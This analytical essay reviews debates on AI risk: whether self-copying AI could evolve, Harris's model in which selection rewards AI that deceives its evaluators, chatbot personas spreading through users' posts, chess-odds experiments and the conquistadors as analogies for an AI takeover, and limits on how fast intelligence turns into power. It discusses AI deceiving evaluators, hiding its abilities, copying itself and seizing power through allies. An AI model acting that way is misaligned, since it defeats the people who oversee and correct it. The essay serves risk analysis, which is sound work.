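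Lewontin's conditions also hold for dogs, which vary, inherit traits and differ in how many puppies they have. But breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient, partly by killing the aggressive ones. So we can't tell from the conditions alone whether evolution will produce selfishness. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through, much as Müller and Cannon accused others of changing the meaning of "intelligence". They say he shows that AI meets the minimal definition, which includes breeding, then predicts the results of blind selection.

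Boudry and Friederich don't think market competition makes selection blind. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers want to survive and regulators investigate crashes. Pan Am went bankrupt partly because of its security failures before the Lockerbie bombing in 1988. They admit that AI may be harder to regulate, since it has many more uses than an aeroplane and engineers understand it less well. They also say that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe. An army could breed AI to kill, just as people have bred dogs to fight.

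The evolvable AI paper objects that this picture assumes central control. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose parameters are public, and users may select for different things from the original developer, such as going viral or getting past filters. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners shaped medieval crops and dogs without a central plan, and their varied tastes pulled the animals in many directions rather than towards one dangerous type. If criminals breed an AI for crime, he says, the harm comes from the criminals' purposes, not from blind evolution.

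Boudry is right about the cause of the harm, but his distinction is of limited comfort to the people harmed. A breeder can also lose control of an animal that someone else bred. A developer can't recall copies of a model after publishing its parameters, and the person who releases a self-copying version may have no control over what its descendants are like.

Boudry published a condensed version of his case in PNAS as *Domesticated, not feral*. He accepted that uncontrolled evolution would be very dangerous but thought the original paper had exaggerated how close it was. The paper's examples included the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a language model rewrites coding agents and keeps promising versions. Boudry pointed out that people chose the coding tests that determine which versions succeed. He also objected to the paper's question about whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment", because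 the coronavirus came from a lineage that had been evolving in the wild for a very long time, whereas AI has never evolved outside human control.

In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered that breeding can go wrong too. Developers can test only how a complex system behaves, and tests may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. An AI that learned to deceive people, through evolution or training, could gain the leverage it needs to start reproducing with variation. Müller and colleagues also note that models have already copied themselves in tests. They don't attribute this to evolution, but they think it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. They had used "Wuhan moment" to mean a disaster that regulation could have made less likely. They want governments to act before being certain of the danger, because the worst outcome is the collapse of human society.

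In a further reply, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that this kind of precaution can lead to deaths, as when governments suspended a Covid vaccine over rare blood clots that the disease caused far more often. He accepts that developers will have to judge AI by its outward behaviour but says dog breeders managed for millennia without knowing genetics. That comparison is too reassuring, because a dog doesn't know what the breeder is looking for. Boudry and Friederich consider an AI that understands the selection criteria and hides its motives. They answer that it would have to be selfish already, and that evolution could explain the selfishness only if it had built up over many generations without developers noticing. This is a good objection to calling such an AI a product of evolution, but it gives no reason to think that developers would detect the AI's motives.

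The two sides disagree more about how near the danger is than about policy. Boudry supports banning the release of self-replicating AI agents and thinks it plausible that someone will eventually release them, by accident or on purpose.

### Where new variants would come from

A self-copying program wouldn't evolve if all its copies were identical, and computers copy files extremely well. Boudry and Friederich compare this with DNA, whose basic copying process gets about one letter in 100,000 wrong. Proofreading and repair usually bring the rate in complex cells down to no more than one in ten billion per generation. Selection needs this kind of accurate but imperfect copying. A computer can check a copy against a short digital fingerprint of the original and discard it if they don't match, so ordinary errors need never accumulate. Boudry and Friederich therefore classify most computer viruses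 as marginal cases of evolution, because some spread more than others but they have no source of mutations.

An AI that copied itself exactly could still spread, but it couldn't adapt. This would make it much easier to defend against, since a fix that worked against one copy would work against them all.

But variation doesn't have to come from mistakes. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list rewriting, extra training, merging models and making new tools as other sources. An agent may also pass on its prompts, saved memories and code while the underlying model stays exactly the same. They propose that regulators check an AI system for five things:

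- whether it can create new instances of itself
- whether those instances inherit anything
- whether what they inherit can change
- whether anything, such as profit or avoiding detection, favours some changes over others
- whether the system can reach outside resources, such as cloud computers

A company's coding agent might already keep memories, rewrite its own tools, compete with other products and use the internet, but it usually can't set up new instances of itself on computers that nobody has given it. That ability, the first item on the list, is therefore the most useful one to watch, and recent tests of self-copying are relevant to it.

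Boudry and Friederich's second objection is that when an AI deliberately rewrites its own code, the changes aren't random, and an intelligent AI might plan its whole evolution. Any danger would then come from intelligent design. But an agent could plan its changes without planning which of them survive. It might write ten new versions of itself, all meant to work faster, and the only one left a month later might be the one that administrators failed to notice. Boudry and Friederich agree that who does the selecting matters more than where the variation comes from. The agent in this example would need to write software competently, but not better than people do.

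### How selection could reward deception

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris builds the kind of formal model that Hendrycks's argument lacked. Each program in the model proposes successors, and its fitness is the amount of computing power that people give them. Biological mutations are small and roughly reversible, but an AI might design a successor very unlike itself, so Harris represents evolution as a branching tree that never returns to an earlier program.

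Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model, and can even fall towards zero if programs keep designing worse successors. To rule this out, Harris assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which reproduces only itself. Locked copies preserve the success a lineage has achieved. With these assumptions, almost the whole population eventually gets close to the highest fitness that any program can reach.

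Harris then divides fitness into two parts:

$$f(c,d) = f_C(c) + f_D(d)$$

Here c is the program's real capability and d is its strategy for deceiving the people who evaluate it. The first term is the computing power it gets by being useful, and the second is the extra it gets by seeming more useful than it is. Harris assumes that programs inherit c and d independently. Total fitness is then highest only when both terms are, so evolution makes the programs as capable and as deceptive as possible.

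A small example shows how deception can win even at the expense of usefulness. An honest locked program has a usefulness of 1.00 and gains nothing from deception, so its fitness is 1.00. A deceptive one has a usefulness of only 0.95 but gains 0.15 by fooling its evaluators, for a total of 1.10. The deceptive kind starts as 1% of the population. Each line grows in proportion to its fitness, so after t generations the ratio of deceptive to honest programs is:

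$$\frac{1}{99} \times \left(\frac{1.10}{1.00}\right)^t$$

| Generation | Deceptive share of the population | Average usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.00 |
| 25 | 10% | 1.00 |
| 50 | 54% | 0.97 |
| 75 | 93% | 0.95 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.95 |

A later program that combined the honest one's usefulness with the deceptive one's tricks would have a fitness of 1.15 and would eventually displace both.

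People control the computing power throughout, so this is a breeder scenario. Harris's result therefore gives Boudry and Friederich less reason to be reassured by domestication, because a breeder who can be fooled may end up breeding programs that deceive. Boudry answers that developers retrain models that seem deceptive, so deception lowers their fitness. In the example, removing just over 9% of deceptive programs in each generation would cancel their advantage. But if inspectors caught 20% of ordinary deceivers and only 5% of a subtler kind, the subtler kind would have a fitness of about 1.05 and would still spread, so human control would again favor programs that escape it.

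The model assumes that developers reward deception, so it can't be used to find out whether real developers do. It also leaves out communication between AI systems, and its people and programs don't adapt to each other's behaviour. Harris suggests basing reproduction on automatic measures of performance instead of human judgement. Programs might still find ways to cheat on the measures, but they would gain nothing by deceiving people.

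Training has already rewarded a chatbot for flattery, which is milder than deception. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, partly because the company had trained it on their thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Human approval had favoured a trait that didn't help users, as Harris's model would predict, and OpenAI then selected against that trait, as Boudry would predict.

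### Personas that spread through their users

Later in 2025, Adele Lopez described a possible small case of selection among chatbots in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Some users, mostly of GPT-4o, had long conversations with a persona that seemed to have awakened and often talked about spirals. Some of these personas encouraged their users to post material online, including prompts, which Lopez calls seeds, meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chats.

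Prompts may meet all the conditions for natural selection, because users copy them, edit them, and repost the ones they find most striking. None of this requires much intelligence. Chain letters spread for decades through promises of good luck for anyone who sent them on and threats of bad luck for anyone who didn't.

It is hard to tell how much copying took place. Two personas might resemble each other because one user borrowed another's prompt, or because GPT-4o tended to talk that way in any long mystical conversation. Only the first would be inheritance. A good test would be to have people who had never seen the persona use either these prompts or others of the same length and tone, and compare how often it appeared. The personas also depended on people for every repost and on OpenAI for the model, so they were far from an ecosystem of independent AI systems.

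### What feral AI could do

If AI systems did start reproducing by themselves, Boudry expects a long arms race rather than the end of humanity. Computer viruses have been around for decades, and some alter their own code to avoid detection, but defenders have always adapted before any virus reached every computer. He thinks domesticated AI would help people hunt feral AI. He also observes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. A biological virus that kills too quickly has less time to spread, so selection often limits how much harm viruses do.

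One exception is a fungus that infects the skin of amphibians. It has probably driven about 90 species to extinction, partly because it can live on tolerant species while it kills off vulnerable ones. Competitors face no such limit because they don't need the species they displace, as with grey squirrels and red squirrels. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the concern in the evolvable AI paper is this kind of competition: AI and people use some of the same resources, so a system that copied itself efficiently would eventually divert things people need to survive.

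Feral AI might not displace people "sooner or later." In 2026, it would run on computers that people build, power and repair. If it took so much electricity that factories and repair crews couldn't work, its numbers would fall. It would also have to beat the AI systems that people had kept under control, which would probably have better hardware. Feral AI could be expensive and very hard to eradicate, as cold viruses are, without displacing anyone. This assessment would change if AI could maintain its own hardware.

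### Substrate-needs convergence

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen argue that AI able to maintain itself would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for people, whatever its goals. They call this substrate-needs convergence, after the physical material, or substrate, of which the AI consists. Ellen's post *The convergent dynamic we missed* gives the argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Hardware wears out, so an AI that survived without people would have to make its own replacement parts. It would run mines, chemical plants and chip factories.
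2. Its parts would keep changing as it learned new code and built new hardware. Each change would affect the surroundings, often in ways that nobody intended.
3. Changes whose effects happened to help produce more such parts would persist and spread.
4. No control system could detect and correct most of these effects. Correcting the detectable ones would leave the undetectable ones to grow.
5. Artificial parts need different conditions from human bodies. Making chips requires temperatures above 1,400°C, for instance, while computers run best in extreme cold.
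6. The environment would therefore change to suit the machinery, until people could no longer live in it.

Ellen reports Landry's estimate that this would take less than 500 years. Selection would be much faster than it was for early life, because the parts could reuse existing code and factories could make new hardware in days or months. Greater intelligence wouldn't protect the AI from the process. Ellen compares the AI to a rat that loses its fear of the smell of cats when infected with toxoplasma. The rat is far more capable than the single-celled parasite, but the parasite still gets to reproduce inside the cat that eats the rat.

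A commenter on the post replies that deliberate engineering already works much faster than selection. An AI could use digital fingerprints to detect corrupted code, and its copies could keep checking one another and switch off any that had changed. If it learned of the danger and cared about people, it could also move its factories to other planets or shut itself down. Ellen answers that checking individual bits is easy compared with checking how thousands of factories affect one another and their surroundings. Ellen also says the reply assumes an AI would stay friendly enough to do these things, which the argument denies.

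Ellen is right that a fingerprint can't detect pollution. But the fourth step also needs the effects that escape correction to build up in one direction for centuries while no human or machine notices the result and changes course. People don't track every effect of their own industry either, but they noticed that certain gases were destroying the ozone layer and largely stopped making them. A change large enough to kill everyone would be easier to detect than the small causes behind it.

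The third step also treats machine parts as if they were organisms. Organisms reproduce and pass on their traits, but factories make chips from a design, and whoever controls the design can change the next batch. Selection could still act on designs, but only if the AI kept using the ones that spread best without checking what else they did.

Self-copying systems could have different physical needs from people without changing the planet to meet them. Factories already melt silicon at over 1,400°C in towns where people live, because furnaces keep the heat inside. People would be in danger if the factories multiplied until they took most of the land, water and energy. Any AI that kept expanding and didn't care about people could cause this, even if it perfectly controlled all its parts.

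## How far skill makes up for a shortage of resources

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence could beat humanity from a poor starting position, while Grace doubts that intelligence would outweigh money, allies and a good reputation. Nobody can measure how large a shortage of resources an AI could overcome in a real conflict, but chess players can measure something similar by removing some of the stronger player's pieces and seeing who wins. They call this handicap "odds", so a player who gives queen odds starts without a queen.

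### What a rating gap means

Elo ratings, which Grace used to compare chess players, rise when a player does better than predicted and fall when the player does worse. The gap between two players' ratings predicts the weaker player's expected score, counting a win as one point and a draw as half:

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{\text{gap}/400}}$$

Equal players can each expect 0.5. The weaker player can expect 0.24 if the gap is 200 points, 0.09 if it is 400, and 0.01 if it is 800. Every extra 400 points multiplies the odds against the weaker player by ten, so a gap of 2,400 points makes them a million to one:

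$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{2400/400}} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}001}$$

Nobody has tested this estimate by playing a million games. It relies on a chain of players with ratings in between, each of whom regularly plays others a few hundred points stronger or weaker. It also assumes both sides start with all their pieces.

### An amateur against Stockfish

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal tested how many extra pieces it takes to overcome a large gap in skill. titotal plays for fun and has an estimated rating of about 1100. The opponent, Stockfish 14, is rated about 3549, roughly 700 points above the best human. With equal pieces, titotal would have one chance in 1.3 million of winning.

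| Missing from Stockfish's side | Games | titotal's material advantage | titotal's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 10 | 30% | About 90% |
| Two bishops | 4 | 18% | About 50% |
| Rook | About 50 | 14% | About 2% |
| Knight | A few | 8% | 0% |

The third column uses the traditional values of nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn. A full side has 39 points, so Stockfish has 30 without its queen.

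titotal won by playing safe moves and trading pieces at every opportunity. If both sides lose all their bishops and knights, 39 points against 30 becomes 27 against 18, and a 30% advantage becomes 50%. Stockfish also has fewer pieces left with which to set traps.

An extra rook is worth only one point less than two extra bishops, but it helped much less. A rook starts in the corner and usually does little until late in the game, so titotal was in effect playing the opening with equal forces. By the time the rook came into play, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference. Similarly, an army would be of little use against an AI that nobody had located.

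Using extra resources also takes skill. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master (the title below grandmaster), perhaps 600 to a good club player, and only about 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will probably soon lose a piece by mistake anyway.

titotal was responding to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that there was no point going into the details because the amateur couldn't expect to win. titotal answers that an amateur with an extra queen can expect to win, and that some disadvantages are too large for any amount of intelligence to overcome. This is certainly true in chess, where a lone king can't checkmate anyone. But the experiment is a poor guide to how large the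 disadvantage has to be, because Stockfish's developers built it for ordinary chess.

### Engines trained to play with missing pieces

The open-source engine Leela Chess Zero also played badly with missing pieces at first. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) reports that the ordinary network played as if a missing bishop were still on the board and neglected the pawns the bishop should have protected. Volunteers then trained networks specifically for these games. According to Kaufman's *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, they trained each one on 100,000 to 500,000 games, usually between a Leela network with missing pieces and a network that imitated human play.

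The resulting bots have beaten some of the best players in the world. In the table, "3 min + 2 s" means the human has three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds for every move.

| Missing from Leela's side | Opponent | Human's time | Score (Leela first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s | 14–2 |
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 min + 10 s | 15–3 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s | 9.5–4.5 |
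| Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | 90 min + 30 s | 22–9 |
| Queen (opponent missing a knight) | Jeffery Xiong | 3 min + 1 s | 14–20 |

Nakamura, one of the world's strongest players at fast chess, did comparatively well to score two points out of 16 at knight odds. Kaufman's *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* reports that other members of the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games without a win. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) adds that Nakamura expected a missing rook to matter more than it did. Nakamura also drew a match at queen odds in bullet chess, where players usually have about a minute each. The match against Lenderman, another grandmaster, was unofficial. Marcogio9's *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024) notes that no engine had ever beaten a grandmaster in an official knight-odds match at that speed.

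The games in Jerusalem took place on 29 November 2025, with prize money to make the players take them seriously. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* calculates that Leela performed like a player rated 2321 when it started without a rook, and 2417 against titled opponents. It ran on a home computer and played up to twelve blitz games at once. Accuracy measures how close a player's moves come to the best ones Stockfish can find. Nobody beat Leela with an accuracy below 97%, and some players lost with more than 90%.

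In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could beat Leela over 30 consecutive games, with Leela starting without its queen and the human without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players, who had three minutes each. Kaufman then gave them an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed before Xiong won the prize, and even he had a losing record on his first day. Kaufman's next challenge has Leela start without either knight, and he predicted that winning it would probably take another player of Xiong's strength.

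These results greatly weaken the evidence from titotal's games. In 2024, Leela's queen-odds bot had a performance rating of 2000 to 2700, depending on how much time its opponents had. If those are ratings on the chess site Lichess, where titotal was rated 1600 for slower games, titotal could expect to score about 9% against the bot at its weakest. With the same extra queen, titotal won 90% of games against Stockfish. titotal's general claim still holds, since Xiong won his match and Leela would lose every time with some larger handicap. But anyone who had used Stockfish to estimate a safe advantage would have greatly underestimated it.

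### How Leela exploits human mistakes

An ordinary chess engine chooses a move by searching through possible replies, its own answers to them, and so on, and it assumes the opponent will find the best reply each time. In a losing position, it rates almost every move as equally hopeless, because a perfect opponent would win after any of them. Once it has found the one reply that escapes a trap, it rates the trap no better than a quiet move, even if the trap would fool most people.

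A chess engine that takes human mistakes into account will set a trap even if its opponent has a safe reply. Suppose a person has to find the only safe reply 40 times in a game, and finds it 95% of the time. The chance of getting through all 40 is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. A player with an extra queen can survive more mistakes than a player with only an extra rook or knight.

More calculation can make an ordinary chess engine worse at playing from a material disadvantage. In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) had the engine Leela play without its queen against a fixed opponent and varied how many positions Leela examined before each move. An ordinary search keeps improving the opponent's imagined replies as it runs. Joshi's method stops improving them after a set number of visits to a position, then picks replies at random, in proportion to how often the search had tried each one up to that point.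 The engine keeps improving its own moves, so it plans more carefully against an opponent who still makes mistakes.

| Positions examined per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with Joshi's method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Joshi reports that the method also raised the Leela bots' ratings against people online by about 150 points. But Kaufman doesn't think Leela's success depends only on human weakness. Any side with less material should avoid even trades, whoever the opponent is, because being behind nine to eight is better than being behind five to four.

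An AI that wanted to overcome people with far more resources would similarly need to know which mistakes they were likely to make. A language model has read a great deal about human mistakes, which might help, but Leela also had hundreds of thousands of practice games, which it could lose without consequence. Leela's developers could build realistic opponents because people have recorded millions of chess games. No such records exist of how people respond to an attempted AI takeover, and people might shut the AI down after one failed attempt.

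### Why more time helps the human

Leela moves quickly at any time control, so a slower game mostly gives its human opponent more time to think. At rook odds, where Leela starts without one of its rooks, it had a performance rating of 2909 in blitz games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, most of whom had three minutes plus two seconds a move. In Jerusalem, where players had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, its performance rating was 2321, almost 600 points lower. The comparison is rough because the two groups of opponents were very different. Many of the Jerusalem players were also young and probably stronger than their ratings, which would make Leela's performance rating there too low.

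A person with an extra piece should win if they play correctly, and more time brings them closer to correct play. Extra calculation helps Leela find better traps but doesn't restore its missing piece. If more time raised the person's success rate per trap in the example above from 95% to 98%, their chance of surviving all 40 traps would rise from 13% to 45%. Even one extra second per move helps. Wins against Leela in the 2026 challenge took more than 70 moves on average, so this added over a minute to the player's original three minutes.

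In *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026), the chess programmer Christopher Whittington objects that very fast games prove nothing because players too easily overlook something obvious. Kaufman agrees that people make more and bigger mistakes in such games, and expects the bot's rating to be several hundred points lower in long ones. Whittington's objection is less persuasive against the Jerusalem results. At the speed played there, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that the bot would be evenly matched with an international master rated about 2400 at rook odds, and with a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 at knight odds. Earlier, in January 2025, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin had won a long match at knight odds, though Kaufman describes it as close in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025).

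The online statistics may exaggerate Leela's strength in other ways. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a forum post that analyses games by handicap and rating, suggests that people stop playing or choose a harder handicap once they start winning. They may also play worse than they could because they copy Leela's speed when they don't need to.

In a real conflict with an AI, people who had more resources would benefit from anything that gave them longer to decide, such as a rule that no AI could move large sums or launch weapons without a delay. An AI that thought much faster than they did would try to create situations in which they had to decide quickly.

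### How the world differs from chess

Chess players can see the whole board, the rules never change, and the two sides take turns. Neither side can recruit allies, invent new pieces or get the other side's pieces to defect. titotal accepts that secrecy, new technology, betrayal and a much wider choice of strategies would all help the more intelligent side.

A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess, lost several times to Leela when it started without its queen, and gave up. When Leela started without both bishops and both knights, the same person won after about nine attempts. Near the end of a game, Leela had so few possible moves that a beginner could check each one for danger. The commenter concluded that superhuman search is much more powerful when it has more options to search. That is plausible, but one beginner's games are only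 a small piece of evidence. The four missing pieces are also a bigger handicap than a missing queen, at 12 points to 9, which might explain the result by itself.

An intelligent AI might also choose when the conflict began by hiding its abilities, as Bostrom's AI does. A commenter on titotal's post argues that people might then have no chance to use their greater resources. Hiding would help the AI only if it could gather money or computers without anyone noticing. The same commenter notes that good human players, the more intelligent side, still beat the computer in strategy games that give it large extra resources at higher difficulty levels.

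titotal's argument on the other side is that the AI's disadvantage could be far larger than 39 points to 30. If people discovered it early, it might face all the world's armies while still depending on people for electricity and servers. However clever it was, it would struggle to "outthink a missile" on its way to the building that housed it.

Other differences between chess and real conflicts favour resources too. Unlike a chess player who loses a rook, a country that loses tanks can replace them. Chess engines can plan many moves ahead because the rules determine what each move does. A political plan with ten steps, each with a 90% chance of working, has only a 35% chance of working as written. An AI could revise the plan along the way, but it would need spare resources to recover from the failures.

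Which set of differences matters more will probably depend on how much the AI could acquire before anyone resisted. The chess engine Leela can reduce its disadvantage only when its opponent makes a mistake. Outside chess, a weak side can also buy what it lacks, steal it, or find allies who already have it.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo describes three small forces that defeated much larger ones in the early sixteenth century.

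| Commander | Own soldiers | Target | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, 1519–1521 | About 500 at first | The Aztec empire, with several million people | Local allies, smallpox |
| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 at first | The Inca empire, which was larger | Civil war, plague, support from some Inca generals |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506–1513 | Usually about 1,000 | Important ports around the Indian Ocean | Local allies, enemies who sometimes had more cannon |

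Kokotajlo thinks conquerors such as Cortés had better technology than their enemies, but not overwhelmingly better. Their guns were slow to reload and their armour didn't make them invincible. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment and trained them to use it. He thinks the conquerors' other advantage was strategic and diplomatic skill, which they learned from earlier conquests. He infers that an AI might take over with abilities only somewhat better than its rivals', and perhaps without any new physical technology.

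Historians put much more weight on local allies. The archaeologist David Carballo says in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the Spanish could not have conquered the Aztecs without them. The most important were the Tlaxcaltecs, who had resisted the empire for decades and supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, along with food, shelter and knowledge of the country. The Spanish lost half their men when they tried to escape from the Aztec capital on the night of 30 June 1520, according to University of Warwick lecture notes. Cortés then regrouped in Tlaxcala.

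Kokotajlo's own figures support this account. For the final assault in 1521, he gives Cortés about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors, so the two armies may have been about the same size. By then Cortés had made up most of his shortage of soldiers, so he didn't win with a few hundred men in the way that Leela wins without a rook.

Disease also helped Cortés. Smallpox struck the Aztec capital while he was regrouping and killed the new emperor, Cuitláhuac. Macmillan's *Making Historical Arguments*, from a history textbook, treats European viruses as at least as significant as military technology. In a comment on Kokotajlo's essay, Matthew Barnett goes further and calls disease the main reason for the American conquests. He points out that Europeans failed to conquer most African societies until the late nineteenth century, though some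 had no better technology than the Aztecs. Africans already had immunity to Old World diseases.

Kokotajlo first responded by limiting his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew the limit after reading three long history books. His best evidence against Barnett is Afonso, who succeeded without a plague or a civil war. But Afonso's task was much smaller, because he wanted ports rather than whole empires. *Myths of military revolution*, an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, argues that before the Industrial Revolution, Europeans expanded mainly by gaining local support and deferring to powerful non-Western states. If so, they had not overcome the resources of the strongest states around them.

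Kokotajlo gives allies a much larger role in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. He describes a military takeover as a diplomatic process that starts small, in which each victory attracts more allies for the next fight. He says 98% of Cortés's army were native allies. An AI takeover might similarly begin as a conflict between groups of people, one of which has AI advisers that gradually take charge.

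Gaining power through allies, as the Spanish did against the Aztecs, is a more plausible route for an AI than attacking directly and alone. But the Spanish conquest doesn't show that superior intelligence would be the reason an AI succeeded this way, since the Spanish were no more intelligent than the Aztecs. An AI might learn quickly enough to make up for having no experience of conquest, as Kokotajlo suggests, but it would still need people with resources who wanted its help.

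The Tlaxcaltecs, who joined Cortés for their own reasons, were used to empires that taxed defeated cities but mostly left them to govern themselves. Carballo thinks this is why they didn't foresee what an alliance with Spain would lead to. They kept some autonomy for the rest of the century, but Spain went on to rule the whole region. A government that used AI to gain a decisive advantage over its rivals could make a similar mistake if it gave the AI control of its weapons and assumed the AI would return that control after the war.

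## How quickly intelligence turns into power in the world

The Aztec capital stood on an island in a lake, so Cortés needed ships for his final assault. His shipwright and Tlaxcaltec workers spent months building thirteen, and porters carried the parts over the mountains to the lake. A cleverer commander might have thought of the ships sooner, but he would still have had to wait for them. An AI trying to gain power would also have to wait for things. People who agree that it would eventually succeed can still disagree about whether it would take a week or thirty years.

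### How one slow step limits a whole project

Amdahl's law, which limits how much extra agents can speed up a shared job, also applies when AI speeds up only part of a project. Let s be the share of the original time that goes to steps nobody can speed up, and suppose everything else becomes k times faster:

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{s + \frac{1-s}{k}}$$

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, and 20 of them go to experiments that nobody can hurry. If an AI does the other 80 weeks of work a hundred times faster, that work takes 0.8 weeks. The whole project then takes 20.8 weeks, which is only about 4.8 times faster.

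| Share of time that can't shrink (s) | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

In the 100-week project, replacing this AI with one a million times faster than people would save less than a week. Cutting the experiments from 20 weeks to 10 would save ten weeks and make the project 9.3 times faster than it was originally. An AI that had already sped up everything else would therefore do best to work on the slow step. How far it could shorten that step varies widely between fields, because mathematics and much of AI research happen inside computers, while a biologist has to wait for cells to grow.

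The formula gives the time one project takes, but not how many projects an AI can run at the same time. A drug trial might last three years whether a company is testing one drug or fifty, but the company testing fifty could end up with dozens of new medicines. Similarly, an AI that could find the laboratories, patients and money for fifty trials might appear to achieve nothing for three years and then suddenly gain a lot of power.

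### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than people. He expects its effect to fall somewhere between transforming the world in days and adding very little. Economists ask how much one more worker or machine would add if everything else stayed the same. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Amodei proposes asking the same question about intelligence.

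He lists five things that could hold back even a very intelligent AI.

| Limit | Amodei's example | What might loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals develop at a fixed speed, and one experiment often has to wait for another | Tests on cells that replace experiments on live animals |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them | Building a bigger particle accelerator sooner |
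| Intrinsic complexity | In a chaotic system, small errors grow so fast that huge computing power adds little foresight | Very little |
| Constraints from humans | Laws on clinical trials, and people's reluctance to change their habits | Better trials, or places with less bureaucracy |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

Amodei expects these limits to matter most at first, then less as AI finds ways around them. He is especially hopeful about research tools such as CRISPR, a method of editing genes. Biologists make roughly one discovery of this importance a year, and he argues that such discoveries account for more than half of progress in biology. He thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often. For each discovery to also take a tenth as long, the steps that intelligence can't speed up would have to account for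 less than a tenth of the time a discovery takes now.

As evidence, Amodei notes that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck, and that many of the discoveries came late. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. The delay is good evidence that a shortage of ideas held CRISPR back, but we know only in hindsight that this oddity of bacteria deserved attention. An AI might have to investigate a thousand other oddities that led nowhere, and many would need their own experiments.

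The fourth limit depends on the AI caring about it. Amodei describes an AI that wouldn't want to break laws or harm people, and he says that an AI without those scruples belongs in a discussion of risks. That AI would face fewer delays, because it wouldn't need patients' consent and, if it wanted to hurt people, wouldn't have to prove that anything was safe. But it would still have to avoid the police, which could slow it down more than paperwork would.

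Amodei's later essays emphasize power more. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) refers to "the enormous returns to intelligence in terms of power in the world" and warns that someone might use AI to seize control by surprise. Amodei wrote that a country with powerful AI facing a country three years behind could be like World War II Marines facing medieval swordsmen. The essay also says that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and that AI will overload regulators unless governments reform that process.

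These claims are compatible, because a cure needs willing patients and a regulator's approval, while a government that wants to spy on its citizens may already have the data and computers it needs. But in the comparison with Marines, factories had already made the rifles. Amodei imagines assigning 10 million of a country's 100 million AI geniuses to drone manufacture. They would need motors, batteries and assembly lines. Just after building the AI, the country would have much better designs than its rival but the same weapons as before. Three years might be long enough to build the new ones, but the comparison doesn't show that.

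Amodei has become more worried about AI that improves AI. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, he predicted that this would probably happen but would matter less than people imagined. By January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he thought AI might be only one or two years from building its successor on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation.

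### The software intelligence explosion

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether better software alone could make AI progress faster and faster. They assume that AI can already do all the work of AI research and that the number of chips stays fixed. They call this acceleration a software intelligence explosion.

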